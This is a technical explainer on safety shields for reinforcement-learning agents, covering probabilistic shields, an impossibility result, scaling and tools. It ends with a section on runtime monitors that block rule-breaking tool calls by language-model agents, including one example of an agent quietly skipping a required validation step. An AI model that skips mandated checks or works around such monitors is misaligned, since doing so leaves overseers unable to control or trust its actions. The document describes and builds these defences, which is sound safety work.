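The car's problem ends when the car stops, but many systems keep running. If a machine has an unavoidable risk of 0.001 per step, the total risk is 2% over 20 steps and 63% over 1,000, and harm is certain in the long run. A shield that looked infinitely far ahead would then be almost as strict as one built from a game. Könighofer and colleagues therefore often use a finite horizon h, such as the length of a mission or the expected life of a battery. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf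 and colleagues, 2020) gives a second reason: errors in the model can add up over time.

An infinite horizon still makes sense if the agent can keep the total risk small. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the values m_h(s) approach the true minimum from below, so a program that stops early underestimates the danger. For the machine above, the true risk is 1, but after 100 rounds the computed value is only 0.095. They therefore use Interval Iteration, an algorithm that also approaches the minimum from above, and their shield relies on the upper bound.

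### Fixed and relative limits

The simplest probabilistic shield is a threshold shield, which permits action a in state s if r_h(s, a) ≤ ν. With ν = 0.01, it lets the car keep speed 5 only if at least 20 cells are free, compared with 15 when the brakes were perfect. Keeping the speed with 20 free cells leaves 15, where the risk is 0.0009. With 19 free cells, it leaves 14, where a brake failure at the first press makes a crash unavoidable and the risk is just over 0.01.

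A threshold shield can run out of permitted actions. Suppose the car presses the brake with 15 free cells ahead and the press fails. The car is now at speed 5 with 10 free cells, and even braking carries a risk of 4.9%, so no action meets the limit. The shield then has to fall back on the least risky actions. It was still correct to allow the first press, because r_h is an average over possible outcomes and this outcome was unlikely.

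*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) avoids empty lists with a relative limit. Its δ-shield permits an action if

δ · r_h(s, a) ≤ m_h(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 (not the transition function). With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has something to choose.

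But a relative limit can block actions whose risk a designer would tolerate and permit actions that are too dangerous. Suppose the designer tolerates a risk of up to ν = 0.1, and the δ-shield uses δ = 0.5, so it permits actions with at most twice the lowest available risk. If the safest action has a risk of 0, the shield blocks an action with a risk of 0.1, even though that risk is acceptable. If the safest action has a risk of 0.1, the shield permits an action with a risk of 0.2, which is too dangerous.

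### A drone in the wind

Könighofer and colleagues tested threshold shields on a delivery drone that had to fly past buildings. Each grid cell had its own wind direction, and at each step the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used limits of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

| Shield | Route the agent learned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | the shortest and narrowest, with a relatively high risk of a crash | lower |
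| ν = 0 | a long detour around a building | lower |
| ν = 0.03 or 0.05 | between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | highest |

The agents with a little tolerance also learned faster than the other two. Stricter limits led to fewer crashes during training. The shield with ν = 0 ruled out the gap between the buildings because a gust there could cause a crash.

The shield applies the limit of 0.05 to the next 20 steps from each state, so the risk of a crash over a whole delivery can be higher. Suppose the wind blows towards a building, and flying beside it for one step has a 0.05 risk of a crash. The shield allows this as long as the drone can then move to safety, and it allows the same thing again at the next step. After five such steps, the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

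### How permitted risks add up

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four steps. In each step, the agent chooses between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which causes harm with probability 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 0.1, so the agent may use B once.

At the first step, the threshold shield permits B, because the agent could pick A from then on and the risk would be exactly 0.1. As long as no harm has occurred, the shield permits B at each later step for the same reason. An agent that always picks B therefore causes harm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34 over the four steps.

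The shield could instead permit B only if the agent hasn't used it before. This keeps the total within the limit, but Könighofer and colleagues object that such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent because of past risks even when nothing went wrong. The shield could also forbid B altogether. That works in this chain, but in other models it can leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist.

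Könighofer and colleagues choose the threshold shield. Like the absolute shield, it permits an action whenever the agent can still meet the specification afterwards. This is enough for the absolute shield, because the agent meets the specification as long as it never leaves the winning region. When some risk is tolerated, the agent must still be able to meet the specification after every step, but it never has to make the choices that would meet it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* already notes that the agent achieves the calculated probability only if its later choices are optimal.

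Dividing the limit equally among the steps doesn't help much either. Each of the four steps would get 0.025, so the shield would never allow B. A less restrictive shield has to keep track of how much risk the agent has already taken. The current state isn't enough to determine this, because in the chain the agent may be in the same state before the fourth step whether it has used B three times or never.

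### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Memory doesn't solve the problem completely. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck and colleagues prove that, for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a decision process with only five states for which no shield has both of these properties:

- *Safety*: whatever policy the agent follows, the probability of harm under the shield is at most ν.
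- *Permissiveness*: if a policy already keeps the probability of harm at or below ν, the shield never changes its choices.

For ν = 0.5, the process can be pictured as a coin toss that sends the agent into a left or a right room. In either room, the agent can be careful, which is harmless, or reckless, which causes harm for certain. The five states are the start, the two rooms, "harmed" and "unharmed". An agent that doesn't randomise has four possible policies:

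| In the left room | In the right room | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0 | yes |
| reckless | careful | 0.5 | yes |
| careful | reckless | 0.5 | yes |
| reckless | reckless | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield has both properties, and an agent is reckless in both rooms. There are two cases.

1. The shield changes the agent's choice in the left room. Now consider an agent that is reckless only in the left room. When this agent gets there, the shield has seen exactly the same history and the same choice, so it changes the choice again. But this agent's policy was within the limit, so the shield isn't permissive.
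2. The shield leaves the choice in the left room alone. It then has to change the choice in the right room, because otherwise the agent comes to harm with certainty. An agent that is reckless only in the right room looks the same to the shield there, so the shield changes its choice too. This policy was also within the limit, and again the shield isn't permissive.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such shield exists. More memory or computing power would not help, because the shield would still lack the agent's plan for the room it didn't enter.

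For other values of ν, the first step can also lead directly to "harmed" or "unharmed". Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The agent enters each room with probability x, goes directly to "harmed" with probability ν − x, and otherwise goes directly to "unharmed". Being reckless in one room gives a total risk of exactly ν, and being reckless in both gives ν + x, so the same proof applies. With ν = 0.1, for example, the total risks are 0.10 and 0.15.

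The conflict disappears at ν = 0. An agent that is reckless in even one room then exceeds the limit, so a shield can block recklessness in both rooms without changing any acceptable policy. In general, a policy has zero risk only if none of its possible histories leads to harm, and a shield can check this for the current history. A limit such as 0.5 applies to all possible histories together, but the shield observes only one of them.

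### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Designing a shield therefore requires an assumption about the histories it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues define one shield that uses the best case for those histories and one that uses the worst case.

The *optimistic shield* keeps a tally of the extra risk that the agent has taken. Let m(s) be the minimal probability of harm without a time limit, and r(s, d) the average risk if the agent picks its action from the probability distribution d. After a history h, the tally is

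Σ_k Pr(h_k) · (r(s_k, d_k) − m(s_k)).

Here h_k is the history up to step k, Pr(h_k) is the probability that the agent follows that history, and the bracket is the extra risk of the agent's choice at that step over the safest choice. The shield permits a choice if the tally, including that choice, is at most ν − m(s_I). Otherwise it allows only the safest actions.

In the chain with actions A and B, m is 0 everywhere, so the limit for the tally is 0.1. Using B once brings the tally to 0.1. Using B again would add 0.9 × 0.1 and bring the tally to 0.19, so the shield blocks the second B. This rule is exactly right for the chain if the agent doesn't randomise.

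In the two rooms, the limit is 0.5. Being reckless in the left room adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 to the tally, which the shield permits. If the coin sends the agent to the right room, the tally there is still 0, so the shield permits recklessness there too. The shield therefore never blocks an agent that is reckless in both rooms, and that agent always comes to harm.

The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that is within the limit. The total risk of a policy equals m(s_I) plus the terms of the tally for *all* possible histories. None of these terms is negative, so the terms along a single history can't exceed the total. The safety guarantee is weak, however, because it ensures only that the choices executed along any single history are compatible with some safe policy.

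The *pessimistic shield* starts from the highest probability of harm under any policy and gives the agent credit for choices that lower it. Once the credit brings the risk down to ν, the agent can choose freely. In the chain, the highest possible risk is 0.344, so the agent needs a credit of 0.244. It earns 0.073, 0.081 and 0.090 by choosing A in the first three steps, which is just enough, so it may choose B in the fourth. In the two rooms, the shield always blocks recklessness because it assumes that the agent would have been reckless in the other room too.

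This shield is safe for every agent but not very permissive. It may interfere whenever the agent's choices so far are compatible with some unsafe policy, even if the agent is following a safe one. When ν = 0, the optimistic and pessimistic shields both reduce to the absolute shield.

The history includes the distributions d_k as well as the actions. An agent that picks B with probability 0.01 has taken far less risk than one that always picks it, even if both happen to pick B. In practice the shields can store a running tally instead of the whole history. But the tally can take infinitely many values, so in general these shields are no longer finite-state machines.

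### Filling up the allowance

The pessimistic shield leaves some of the tolerated risk unused. In the two-room example, a shield could let the agent be reckless in the left room only and still be safe. It couldn't permit anything more without exceeding the limit, so Heck and colleagues call it *saturated*. Another saturated shield permits recklessness only in the right room. Shields in between let the agent be reckless with probability up to p in the left room and 1 − p in the right.

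Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the proof doesn't provide an algorithm. Their practical method works towards one from a log of the agent's behaviour:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take the next pair from the log, consisting of a history and the choice the agent made after it.
3. Compute the highest probability of harm that any agent could cause if the shield also permitted this choice.
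4. If the result is at most ν, permit the choice from now on. Otherwise leave the shield as it is.

Every intermediate shield is safe. The order of the log matters because an early, useless risk can use up the allowance for a useful one later.

The shield can also learn while the agent is running, but it may add permitted choices only between episodes. Suppose it updated during an episode in the two-room example. In one run, the agent is in the left room and proposes to be reckless, and the shield allows it because this alone is within the limit. In another run from the same starting shield, the agent lands in the right room and the shield allows it to be reckless there. Each updated shield is safe by itself, but the procedure as a whole lets the agent be reckless in both rooms. With updates only between episodes, the shield blocks a new choice the first time and may permit it from the next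 episode onwards.

### What happened in the tests

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on a slippery corridor, two drone-delivery grids and a battery-management task. The agents were either greedy (trained without regard to safety), timid (trained to prefer safe choices) or random. For the greedy agent on the smaller drone grid, with ν = 0.2, the results were:

| Shield | Probability of harm | Share of choices permitted |
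|---|---|---|
| none | 0.240 | 100% |
| safest actions only | 0.000 | 21% |
| δ-shield | 0.000 | 21% |
| δ-shield with an additive limit | 0.240 | 100% |
| optimistic | 0.242 | 100% |
| pessimistic | 0.000 | 21% |
| built from a log | 0.200 | 66% |
| built between episodes | 0.160 | 54% |
| built from a log, without memory | 0.054 | 24% |

The ordinary δ-shield was as strict as an absolute shield in all the tests because a harmless policy always existed, which made the minimal risk 0. The additive version, which limits the difference between an action's risk and that of the safest action instead of the ratio, often either allowed every action or behaved like an absolute shield.

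With a random agent in the corridor and ν = 0.05, the optimistic shield permitted almost every choice, and the agent came to harm with probability 0.73. The shield was so permissive because the tally includes the factor Pr(h_k), and in a random environment any particular history soon becomes very unlikely. Even a reckless choice then adds almost nothing to the tally, although the agent may be making similar choices on thousands of other histories. The pessimistic shield blocked about as much as the absolute one.

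The shields built from experience came closest to using the full risk allowance without exceeding it. They need a lot of data, though, because each permission applies to one exact history, and a random agent rarely repeats a history, even in a log of a million steps. On the smaller drone grid with ν = 0.2, the shield built from a random agent's log permitted 72% of choices, no more than the absolute shield. A version that grants permissions per state, regardless of history, permitted 81% while keeping the risk at 0.027. For the greedy agent in the table, however, ignoring the history removed most of the benefit.

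These figures depend on exact knowledge of the probabilities.

### Letting the agent plan its risk

The theorem assumes that the agent reveals its choices only when it makes them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues change this. Their shield adds a *safety level* q to every state, which works like the violation budget in their 2026 shield and starts at ν. In each step, the agent picks an action (or a distribution over actions) and also a level α(s′) for every possible next state s′. The shield accepts this if

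- the average of the α(s′), weighted by the probabilities of reaching the states s′, is at most q, and
- no α(s′) is below the upper bound on the minimal risk from s′.

In the two-room example, the agent starts at level 0.5. Before the coin toss, it can assign level 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which lets it be reckless in the left room but requires it to be careful in the right. It can also do the opposite, or assign 0.5 to both rooms and be reckless with probability one half in each. Because the agent must commit to a plan for both rooms before it knows where it will land, the shield has the information that was missing in the theorem.

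In the chain, the level starts at 0.1. Choosing B leads to harm with probability 0.1, and "harmed" always has level 1, so it adds 0.1 to the average level of the next states. The average can't exceed 0.1, so the other next state gets level 0 and the shield forbids B from then on. Choosing A leaves the level at 0.1.

The safety proof shows by induction on n that, from a state at level q, the probability of harm within n steps is at most q. This holds for n = 0 because a safe state has a risk of 0 and an unsafe one has level 1. If it holds for n steps, each next state s′ has a risk of at most α(s′) over the following n steps. The average of these levels is at most q, so the claim also holds for n + 1 steps. Since the agent starts at level ν, its total risk is at most ν, both during training and afterwards.

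The agent also loses no reward compared with the best policy within the limit if the shield uses the exact minimal risk. If the shield uses an upper bound instead, the loss shrinks to zero as the bound gets tighter, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below ν. But the agent now has to learn how to assign levels as well as how to act, which can slow learning.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined this shield with the learning algorithm PPO and compared the result, PPO-shield, with ordinary PPO and two constrained learners. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty for harm during training, and constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each policy update to keep expected harm within a limit. The tasks were media streaming, two grids with bombs, two grids with lava beside a bridge, and Pacman. The tolerated probability of harm was between 0.001 and 0.05.

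PPO-shield stayed within the limit throughout training in every task, and it reached or nearly reached the maximum reward of 1 in the four grids with bombs or lava. It learned slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO in most tasks and much more slowly in the two bridge tasks, where ordinary PPO went straight for the goal while the shielded agent had to find the bridge or a way around the lava.

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the safety constraint but earned clearly less reward. The very small limits might have been the reason, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues repeated some of the tests with a limit of 0.5. CPO then reached the optimum in media streaming and the simpler bomb grid, though much more slowly than PPO-shield. PPO-Lagrangian still didn't converge in either.

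As in the two-drone experiment, the shielded agent started with more information than the other agents. The results therefore don't show that PPO-shield would beat a constrained learner that had the same safety model.

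## How large a problem can be handled, and with which tools?

A program can solve a safety game in time proportional to the game's size, so the difficulty is how quickly that size grows. The game pairs every state of the rule with every state of the environment, and each further rule or safety-relevant quantity multiplies the number of combinations. In the 100-litre tank, six valve histories and 100 levels give 600 combinations. If the rule also limited the temperature, with 100 one-degree steps, there would be 60,000. Two tanks whose valves must never be open at the same time have 600 × 600 = 360,000 combinations, and three such tanks have 216 million.

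Designers can avoid some of this growth by leaving out whatever the rule doesn't need. If the temperature affects only the energy bill, the shield can ignore it. Two tanks that share neither a rule nor a water supply can have separate shields, so the sizes add up instead of multiplying. But if several robots share a corridor, a rule against collisions depends on all their positions, so the designer can't leave any of them out.

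### Rules about speed, acceleration and jerk

Rules about motion enlarge the game because a shield for a limit of order k must store k positions, just as the valve rule (k = 2) required two stored settings. Speed has order 1, acceleration order 2, and jerk, the change in acceleration, order 3. If s_t is a car's position at step t, its jerk is s_t − 3s_{t−1} + 3s_{t−2} − s_{t−3}. This involves four positions, but the shield stores only three because the fourth, s_t, is the next position. It permits an action only if every next position the action could lead to is acceptable.

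Cano and colleagues prove that less memory isn't always enough by constructing a game in which the environment reveals a 0 or a 1. The play then passes through k − 1 identical-looking cells before the controller has to repeat the number. A shield that stores the last k states still has the number in memory, but one that stores only the last k − 1 has just the identical cells.

With |S| positions there are |S|^k histories of length k, and the time to compute the shield is O(|S|^(k+1) · |A|). A limit on jerk requires k = 3, so a road with 1,000 cells has a billion histories. Most are impossible, because a car can't jump from one end of the road to the other. If it can reach at most ten cells in one step, only 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 histories remain.

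The program can discard still more histories by solving the rules in order: position, then speed, then acceleration and so on. Each level keeps the rules of the levels below, so a history can be safe at one level only if it is safe at the level below once its oldest position is removed. The program skips all other histories, and the resulting shield is exactly as permissive as one computed directly.

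Cano and colleagues compared three methods on a laptop, for a car on a two-dimensional grid. They stopped each run after 60 seconds:

| Grid | Limits on derivatives | Storing k + 1 positions | Storing k positions | Level by level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 471 × 121 | four | over 60 s | 48.1 s | 19.1 s |
| 541 × 121 | the same four | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s |
| 541 × 121 | four looser ones, faster car | over 60 s | over 60 s | over 60 s |
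| 21 × 21 | five | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.5 s |
| 21 × 21 | five others | 46.5 s | 5.4 s | 6.5 s |

In the first two rows, the lower levels removed about 90% of the candidates before the program reached the higher levels. In the third row, the lower levels removed nothing, and every method ran out of time. The gain therefore depends on how strict the lower limits are. In the last row, the program discarded no candidates until the fifth level, where it skipped 59% of them, and going level by level took slightly longer than the direct method.

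### Rules that change on the way

A robot in an unknown building discovers obstacles as it moves, so its safety rule keeps changing. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that sees only a small square around itself, divided into 20 × 20 = 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every arrangement of obstacles in advance would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games, which is more than 10¹²⁰. Solving a new game at every step avoids this but takes time while the robot is moving.

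Their solution is to prepare 400 shields, one for each cell that might be blocked. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program combines the matching shields in two steps:

1. It permits an action only if all of these shields permit it.
2. It removes the dead ends that this creates.

Suppose a robot that can't reverse is about to enter a corridor that forks into two exits. If only one exit is blocked, entering is safe because the robot can leave by the other. The shield for each case therefore permits it to enter. But if both exits are blocked, the robot has no safe action at the fork, so the second step removes the fork and then forbids entering the corridor.

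To remove the dead ends, the program runs the usual game algorithm on the remaining actions. This is faster than starting from scratch because the individual shields have already excluded many actions. For the chosen grid, the result is the same as if the shield were computed from scratch. The proof relies on each shield being the most permissive for its own rule, so that no safe action is missing from the combination.

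The robot also has to avoid obstacles it can't see yet. The shield treats everything outside the visible square as unsafe, so it permits only actions after which the robot could stay inside the square forever. After each step, the program computes a shield for the new surroundings. If that shield has no safe action for the robot's current state, the program keeps using the old one. This works only if the obstacles don't move.

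Preparing the shields took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. In tests on 70 random navigation tasks, adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than solving a new game. But the model's time step was 0.1 seconds, so a delay of a few seconds would be too long for a robot that keeps moving. The robot also sometimes got stuck, which Corsi and colleagues describe as a known problem of shielding.

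### Rules about numbers

A grid loses precision because it replaces a continuous quantity with finitely many cells. *Temporal logic modulo theories* instead lets formulas contain comparisons between numbers, such as y > 1, in place of simple propositions. The "theory", for example integer arithmetic, determines which values the numbers can take and the rules they follow.

Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, give a small example. In every step, the environment picks an integer x and the system answers with an integer y. Two rules apply:

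- If x < 2, then y > 1 in the next step.
- If x ≥ 2, then y < x in the same step.

There are infinitely many integers, but the rules depend only on which comparisons are true. For this purpose the environment has just three different moves:

| Environment's move | Is y > 1? Is y < x? Possible answers |
|---|---|
| x < 2 | yes/no, no/yes, no/no |
| x = 2 | yes/no, no/yes |
| x > 2 | yes/yes, yes/no, no/yes |

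A program can compute such a table, add it to the rules as an extra formula, and then solve an ordinary Boolean game. The system can win this game exactly when it can win the original, so the translation never misses an existing shield, as a coarse grid can.

In the example, no shield exists. The environment plays x = 1, which requires y > 1 in the next step, and then x = 2, which requires y < 2 in that same step. No integer y satisfies both. If y could be any real number, the system could play 1.5 every time and obey both rules.

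An automaton that describes the environment's whole winning strategy may be too large for a designer to understand. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore search for the shortest way to break the rule, first in one step, then in two, and so on. For two steps, the program asks whether the statement

∃x₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₀ ∀y₁: the rule is broken

is true, and if so, which values of x₀ and x₁ make it true. Here it returns 1 and 2. This is an *unconditional* explanation, because the environment's moves don't depend on the system's answers. Sometimes the environment can win only by reacting. The program then looks for a *conditional* explanation, in which the order of the quantifiers is ∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁. If a safety rule has no shield, a conditional explanation always exists for some number of steps.

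Explanations can reveal mistakes in the model. For a drone in the wind, one explanation showed that the modelled gusts were too strong for the drone to handle, whatever it did. In another, the wind changed direction from one step to the next, which the designer could rule out as unrealistic.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested two versions of each of eight industrial specifications, with 2 to 19 variables. The true-or-false translation took 3 to 7 seconds to compute, and an unconditional search over 100 steps with it took 8 to 14 seconds. A conditional search over only 10 steps took 6 to 90 minutes, and over 20 steps it produced no result for half the specifications.

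The method also works only for a part of the logic in which a program can always decide whether a shield exists. The tank's model requires a richer logic because it carries numerical values from one step to the next when it adds the inflow to the previous level.

### Computing the shield at run time

All the shields described so far require a program to analyse every state beforehand, including states the agent will never visit. In 2020, Könighofer and colleagues proposed analysing only the states the agent could reach soon, in the time between its decisions. A service robot in a long corridor, for example, has no decision to make until the next junction, so the program can use that time to work out which turns will be safe.

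They tested this *online shielding* on a version of the computer game Snake, in which two snakes collect apples and must not collide. A snake can choose a direction only at crossings. When it enters a corridor, the program does the following:

1. It lists every position the other snake could have reached by the time the first snake arrives at the next crossing, with the probability of each.
2. From each of these positions, it follows all possible moves of both snakes for another h steps.
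3. For each direction available at the crossing, it computes the probability of a collision, assuming the safest choices afterwards.
4. It blocks the directions that are too risky compared with the safest one.

If the other snake makes a choice in the meantime, the program can update the result.

With h up to 17, every computation took less than a second. With h = 20, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Near h = 30, the average exceeded ten seconds and the worst cases took minutes, because the time grows exponentially with h. For comparison, computing a complete shield in advance for a similar game had taken about six hours with a horizon of only ten steps. Making the snakes longer hardly affected the online computation, even though it greatly increases the number of positions in the whole game.

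Online shielding has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so the agent must be able to wait if the result is late. Its guarantee also covers only the next h steps, so an action that looks safe within this horizon may lead to a state in which every action is dangerous.

After training with a simple form of Q-learning, the shielded snake won 96 of 100 games and the unshielded one 54. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, then tested deep Q-learning with rewards that encouraged the snake to take risks. They played 1,000 games with each trained agent, with and without a shield:

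| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 870 | 913 |
| shield | 698 | 906 |
| shield and a penalty for every blocked action, strict limit | 776 | 919 |
| shield and a penalty for every blocked action, loose limit | 741 | 925 |

The penalties were meant to teach the agent which actions are unsafe, but they only partly made up for the missing experience. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties were hard for the agent to learn from, because a blocked action might have caused a collision only several steps later. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield still needs one after training.

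### Tempest and TempestPy

Most of these methods exist only as research prototypes. Tempest, a more general tool, computes shields for probabilistic environments. It extends Storm, which calculates how likely a model is to satisfy a formula. Until recently, users had to read Tempest's output table and connect it to their learning software themselves. In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer presented TempestPy, a Python library that makes this connection through Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and environments.

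A user gets from a model to a working shield in five steps:

1. Describe the environment in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models. The description lists the variables, such as the agent's coordinates, and how each action changes them.
2. Write the safety formula. For example, `Pmin=? [F<=15 "unsafe"]` asks for the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps.
3. Let the library calculate the risk of every action in every state. It does this once, before training, and stores the results.
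4. Choose the tolerated probability ν, say 0.05. Since the stored risks don't depend on ν, the user can try another value without repeating the calculation.
5. Put a "wrapper" around the environment. At every step, it looks up the current state and gives the learning algorithm an action mask, which is a list with "true" for each permitted action and "false" for each forbidden one.

If there is lava to the north, the mask for (north, east, south, west) might be (false, true, true, true). This wrapper acts as a preemptive shield, and a second wrapper in the library acts as a post-posed shield.

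Writing the model is usually the hardest step, but software generates it for some practice environments. Pranger and Könighofer built such environments by extending MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, with slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other moving characters. The generated model matches the environment by construction.

One of these worlds is the "slippery cliff", where agents without a shield kept falling into lava. Its formula is `Pmin=? [F "AgentLava"]`, which has no time limit. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with shields at ν = 0.01 and ν = 0.001, using a version of PPO that accepts masks. Both shields kept the agent at a distance from the lava that depended on ν, and both agents earned high rewards early in training.

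Tempest can also handle games with several players. In each state, one player chooses the action, and chance may affect the outcome. The formula names the players that the shield protects, and the calculation assumes that all the others work together to cause harm. In one of the grid worlds, an adversary that patrols a fixed route can catch the agent. The formula for this world named only the agent, and the shield used ν = 0, so it had to keep the agent from being caught whatever the adversary did. The agent soon learned to reach its goal.

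Earlier versions of Tempest had no sound algorithm for these games, so the risks they calculated were not guaranteed to be accurate. The 2026 version uses a sound algorithm by default.

### What stops larger problems

Tempest stores and processes every state individually, so it is limited to small state spaces, as Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge. They don't report how many states their test models had or how long the calculations took.

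Cano and colleagues use a 541 × 121 grid, which has 65,461 positions. Their program, too, lists states individually, and it has to handle several histories for each position. The finest grid for Corsi and colleagues' robot has about 34,000 cells in the visible area, counting both position and heading. Both problems describe a single vehicle in two dimensions. A robot arm with six joints, each with ten possible angles and ten possible speeds, would have 100⁶ states, or a trillion.

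*Symbolic* methods can handle larger problems by storing a formula that describes a whole set of states instead of listing each one. A short formula such as "the level is between 4 and 93" can replace a long list. Corsi and colleagues already use this technique, storing the formulas as compact graphs called binary decision diagrams. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add it to TempestPy, and Cano and colleagues propose it for their own program. How much it helps depends on the shape of the safe region, since an irregular region may need a formula almost as long as the list.

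## Can the construction govern language-model agents that use tools?

Language-model agents now handle customer service, which has far more states than any grid because a company's databases can hold almost anything and its customers can type anything. No program could list all these states. A shield is still possible, though, because a rule about refunds may need an automaton with only two safe states.

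These agents act by writing text. Some of the text is a *tool call*, such as `refund(order=17, amount=40)`. Software runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Training can teach a model to follow the company's rules, but *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that it can't guarantee this, because the model's choices are probabilistic. A shield can check each call before the software runs it. The parts of the construction carry over as follows:

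| Part of the construction | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|
| environment | the tools, the databases and the people who write to the agent |
| action | a tool call with its arguments |
| label | a fact extracted from the latest result or message, such as "identity confirmed" |
| trace | the record of calls and results |
| specification automaton | the company's rule |
| abstraction automaton | a model of which results each tool can return |

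### The refund rule as an automaton

Take the rule "never issue a refund before the customer is identified". In temporal logic it is

(¬refund U confirmed) ∨ G ¬refund.

The second part covers runs in which nobody ever identifies the customer, and it keeps the rule a safety property.

Let the label be "confirmed" if the previous call has just identified the customer, and "none" otherwise. The shield then needs two states, plus an error state that it never reaches:

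| State | Label | Permitted calls | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| unidentified (start) | none | all except "refund" | unidentified |
| unidentified | confirmed | all | identified |
| identified | either | all | identified |

Here is a run in which the agent is in a hurry:

| Step | Label | Proposed call | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | refund | blocks it |
| 0 | none | look up the customer by email | allows it, but the tool finds nobody |
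| 1 | none | refund | blocks it |
| 1 | none | look up the customer by name and postcode | allows it, and the tool finds the customer |
| 2 | confirmed | refund | allows it |

A blocked call never reaches the tools, so it doesn't start a new step. The lookup's result changes the state. If the call itself changed the state, the failed lookup at step 0 would have unlocked the refund.

A real shop also has to make sure that the identified customer owns the order. A single automaton with two safe states can't do that for thousands of customers, but the software can run a separate copy for each order. Each copy is finite, even though nobody knows beforehand how many copies there will be.

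### When is checking the next call enough?

The refund rule can be enforced without solving a game, because a customer-service agent can always decline to issue a refund, whereas a car can't stop instantly. Every state in which the rule hasn't been broken is therefore winning, so checking only the next call permits exactly the same calls as a shield that plans ahead.

This changes when the agent has duties. Suppose the agent must email a receipt for any refund before it ends the conversation, and may send email only to a confirmed address. The agent issues a refund, which breaks neither rule. It then checks the address with a tool and finds that it is invalid. Now the agent can't send the receipt or end the conversation without breaking a rule.

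A game would reveal this problem in advance if its model included that the address check can fail. The shield would then forbid the refund until the agent has confirmed the address. A check without such a model would allow the refund, just as the one-step check allowed the car to keep its speed.

### Systems that check the next call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each proposed tool call against rules instead of solving a game. Developers write the rules in a small language with words such as "before" and "after". When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run and translates the rules and the record into a formula. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers, text and other data can be true, then determines whether the extended record still obeys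 the rules. If it doesn't, the model must write the call again, with a penalty on the rejected version, until a call passes or the attempts run out.

One of Agent-C's rules resembles the refund rule but is stricter. Before the agent may read an order's details, it must have successfully looked up the customer, and the order must exist and belong to that customer. Agent-C also queries the shop's database to check this, because the record of calls may not show who owns the order.

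Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline:

| Model | Rules obeyed, without and with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4%, 100% | 71.8%, 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7%, 100% | 66.1%, 70.6% |

The last column counts a task only if the agent also followed the policy, so some of the gain may come from tasks that the unshielded agent finished by breaking a rule.

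*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) enforces rules that come with *skills*, packages of instructions, scripts and tools for a particular kind of task. It uses a language model to translate a skill's documentation into formal rules, and an SMT solver then checks the record and the pending call against them. VIGIL can block a forbidden call or one whose precondition is missing, but it checks open duties only when the run ends, so it doesn't plan ahead either.

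In one VIGIL example, an agent processes video from a moving car. It estimates the camera's motion and uses the estimate to find moving objects, but skips the required validation. Each tool call looks fine by itself, and the final file passes its format check. VIGIL detects the problem because it tracks which later call uses the unvalidated estimate.

On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL detected 69 of 72 violations and raised 8 false alarms in the 80 harmless runs. AgentSpec, an earlier system from *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025), detected 34 violations and raised 12 false alarms. These tests measure only detection, not how often an agent would finish its task after a block.

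ContrAgent, a system from September 2026, is closest to the refund automaton above. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents each rule as a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, if the policy service supplies valid authorisation data, the agent refunds only amounts within the authorised limit. The assumption and the guarantee each define a deterministic automaton. ContrAgent updates both automata as the run proceeds and blocks any call that would permanently violate the contract. It removes the blocked call from its record, so the automata follow only executed calls, as a post-posed shield must.

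ContrAgent looks for conflicts between contracts beforehand, but it doesn't solve a game to find them. It checks whether *some* run could satisfy all the contracts. The two receipt rules would pass this test, because the address check might succeed. Solving a game would answer the harder question of whether the agent can satisfy the rules whatever the tools return.

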